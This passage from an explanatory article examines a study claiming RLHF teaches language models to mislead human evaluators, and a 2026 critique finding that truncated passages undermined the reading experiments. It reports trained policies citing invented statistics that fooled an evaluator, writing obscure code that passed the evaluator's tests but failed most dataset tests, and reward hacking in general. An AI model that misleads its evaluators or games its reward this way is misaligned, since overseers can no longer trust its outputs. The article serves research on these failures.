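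Careless judging doesn't explain the results. Depending on the experiment, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, so a few easily misled people can't account for the average. Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540 before).

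The samples suggest how the outputs misled people. One trained policy supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. A trained programming policy wrote a tangled program that passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the dataset's. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but the evaluator found the error because the program was clearly structured.

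Wen's team also trained policies directly on the known answers. Correctness rose, and the number of wrong outputs that evaluators approved increased far less than after ordinary training. The team took this improvement as a sign that its training code worked. The control suggests that PPO could improve the policy when the reward was right, but it doesn't test whether the reward models could identify a right answer, because it didn't use them.

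### A policy that couldn't see the answer

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the study and reran the reading experiment with the general reward (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). As in the original study, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Each of their trained policies gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The supervised model that came with the code already answered B 88.5% of the time.

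The code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it rated about 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text.

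This left the policy little room to improve. Suppose 13% of the examples contained enough information, and the policy answered all of those correctly and guessed the rest. Its accuracy would be $0.13 + 0.87 \times 0.5$, or about 57%, compared with about 52% for the starting model. On 250 questions, the standard error is about 3 points, so even a policy that reached 57% might have been hard to distinguish from one that had learned nothing. A policy could score higher than 57%, because the wording of the options can sometimes give an answer away. The control trained on known answers did improve, so the policy had some room to learn if that run used the same shortened passages.

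Readers of the paper had little chance of spotting the problem. An appendix table omits the passage from the task-specific reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's inputs, even though the code gave the policy a shortened version.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setup by replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and giving both the policy and the reward model the whole passage. They also rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before it answered. To separate the effects of these changes, they ran another version with the new model and prompts but with the same text missing as before.

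| Setup | Passage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Shortened for the policy, absent for the reward model | About 52% → about 50% |
| Newer model and prompts | Same as the original | Little better than chance |
| Newer model and prompts | Complete for both | 49% → 72% |

With complete passages, reward and accuracy rose together, the opposite of the original result. The last two rows differ only in whether the passages were missing text, which is strong evidence that the missing text held accuracy down.

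The middle row weakens another of the critics' claims. They attribute the original reward hacking (gaining reward without doing the task better) entirely to the missing information, but they also report that it had already disappeared in this version, which still lacked that information. The newer model or the new prompts must therefore have contributed to the change, and the critics didn't test which.

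The disappearance also depends on how reward hacking is defined. Chandna and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking only if its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Wen's team required only that approval rise much more than correctness, so a policy that earned more reward while its accuracy stayed near chance could still qualify. Only human evaluators could establish whether the middle version misled people, and the critics did not repeat the human experiments.

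The critics also tested only one of the three settings. Each run took eight large graphics cards about three days, which strained an academic budget. They expected the other reading policy to have the same fault, because its reward model was also trained without the passage. In the programming experiment, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read, but the critics doubted that it explained most of the programming result.

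### Bug or design?

The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. It said it had never instructed the policies to deceive people or explicitly rewarded them for doing so. It added that many companies still shorten texts to save computing power, and that withholding the passage from the reward model simulated people who have no time to check a long article.

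The last argument has some merit, because reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace and the evaluators had three. But an evaluator with the passage can still look up a quotation in that time, while a reward model without the passage can't detect even an invented one. The task-specific reward model had also learned from the judgments of people who had no time limit and who, according to the critics, had a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine.

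The reply also fits poorly with the paper's description of its training as standard practice. If the team withheld the information on purpose, the study is closer to a deliberate breakdown than to an ordinary run, and the paper should have told readers so. If the omission was accidental, it was the kind of bug the first check should catch, like the reversed sign in 2019, though much harder to notice in the output.

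No one has refuted the finding that people with limited time made more errors when they judged these policies' outputs. The dispute is about why the policies became misleading. The reading experiments are now poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the policy and the reward model both have access to the facts. They are better evidence about training on approval from judges who can't check what they approve. Chandna and colleagues accept that this kind of training can lead models to mislead people, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. The GPT-4o update raises a related worry because users who vote on personal advice can seldom check it either.

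### Could the policy have succeeded?

Before calling a poor result a failure of RLHF, a reader should check that the policy could have produced a good one. The first step is to find the exact text that the policy and the reward model received, after any shortening. A description of the dataset isn't enough, because QuALITY's passages were complete until the training program cut them. If the code is public, printing one training example as the policy received it takes a few minutes and would have exposed this fault.

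When the code isn't available, the starting model's accuracy is a useful clue. A model that gets 52% on questions with two options is barely beating chance. The task may be too hard for it, or its input may be missing something, and RLHF would not be the cause of either problem. The spread of answers is another clue, since a policy that almost always picks the same letter is not using the question.

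A control run on known answers helps if it receives exactly the same input as the main run. If accuracy still doesn't rise, the problem is probably in the model, the input or the training code rather than the human feedback. If accuracy rises with known answers but not with the learned reward, the reward is the most likely cause, and the next step is to check whether it had enough information to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

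The GPT-4o update needs no such control, because OpenAI already had an earlier version of the model that behaved better with the same users.
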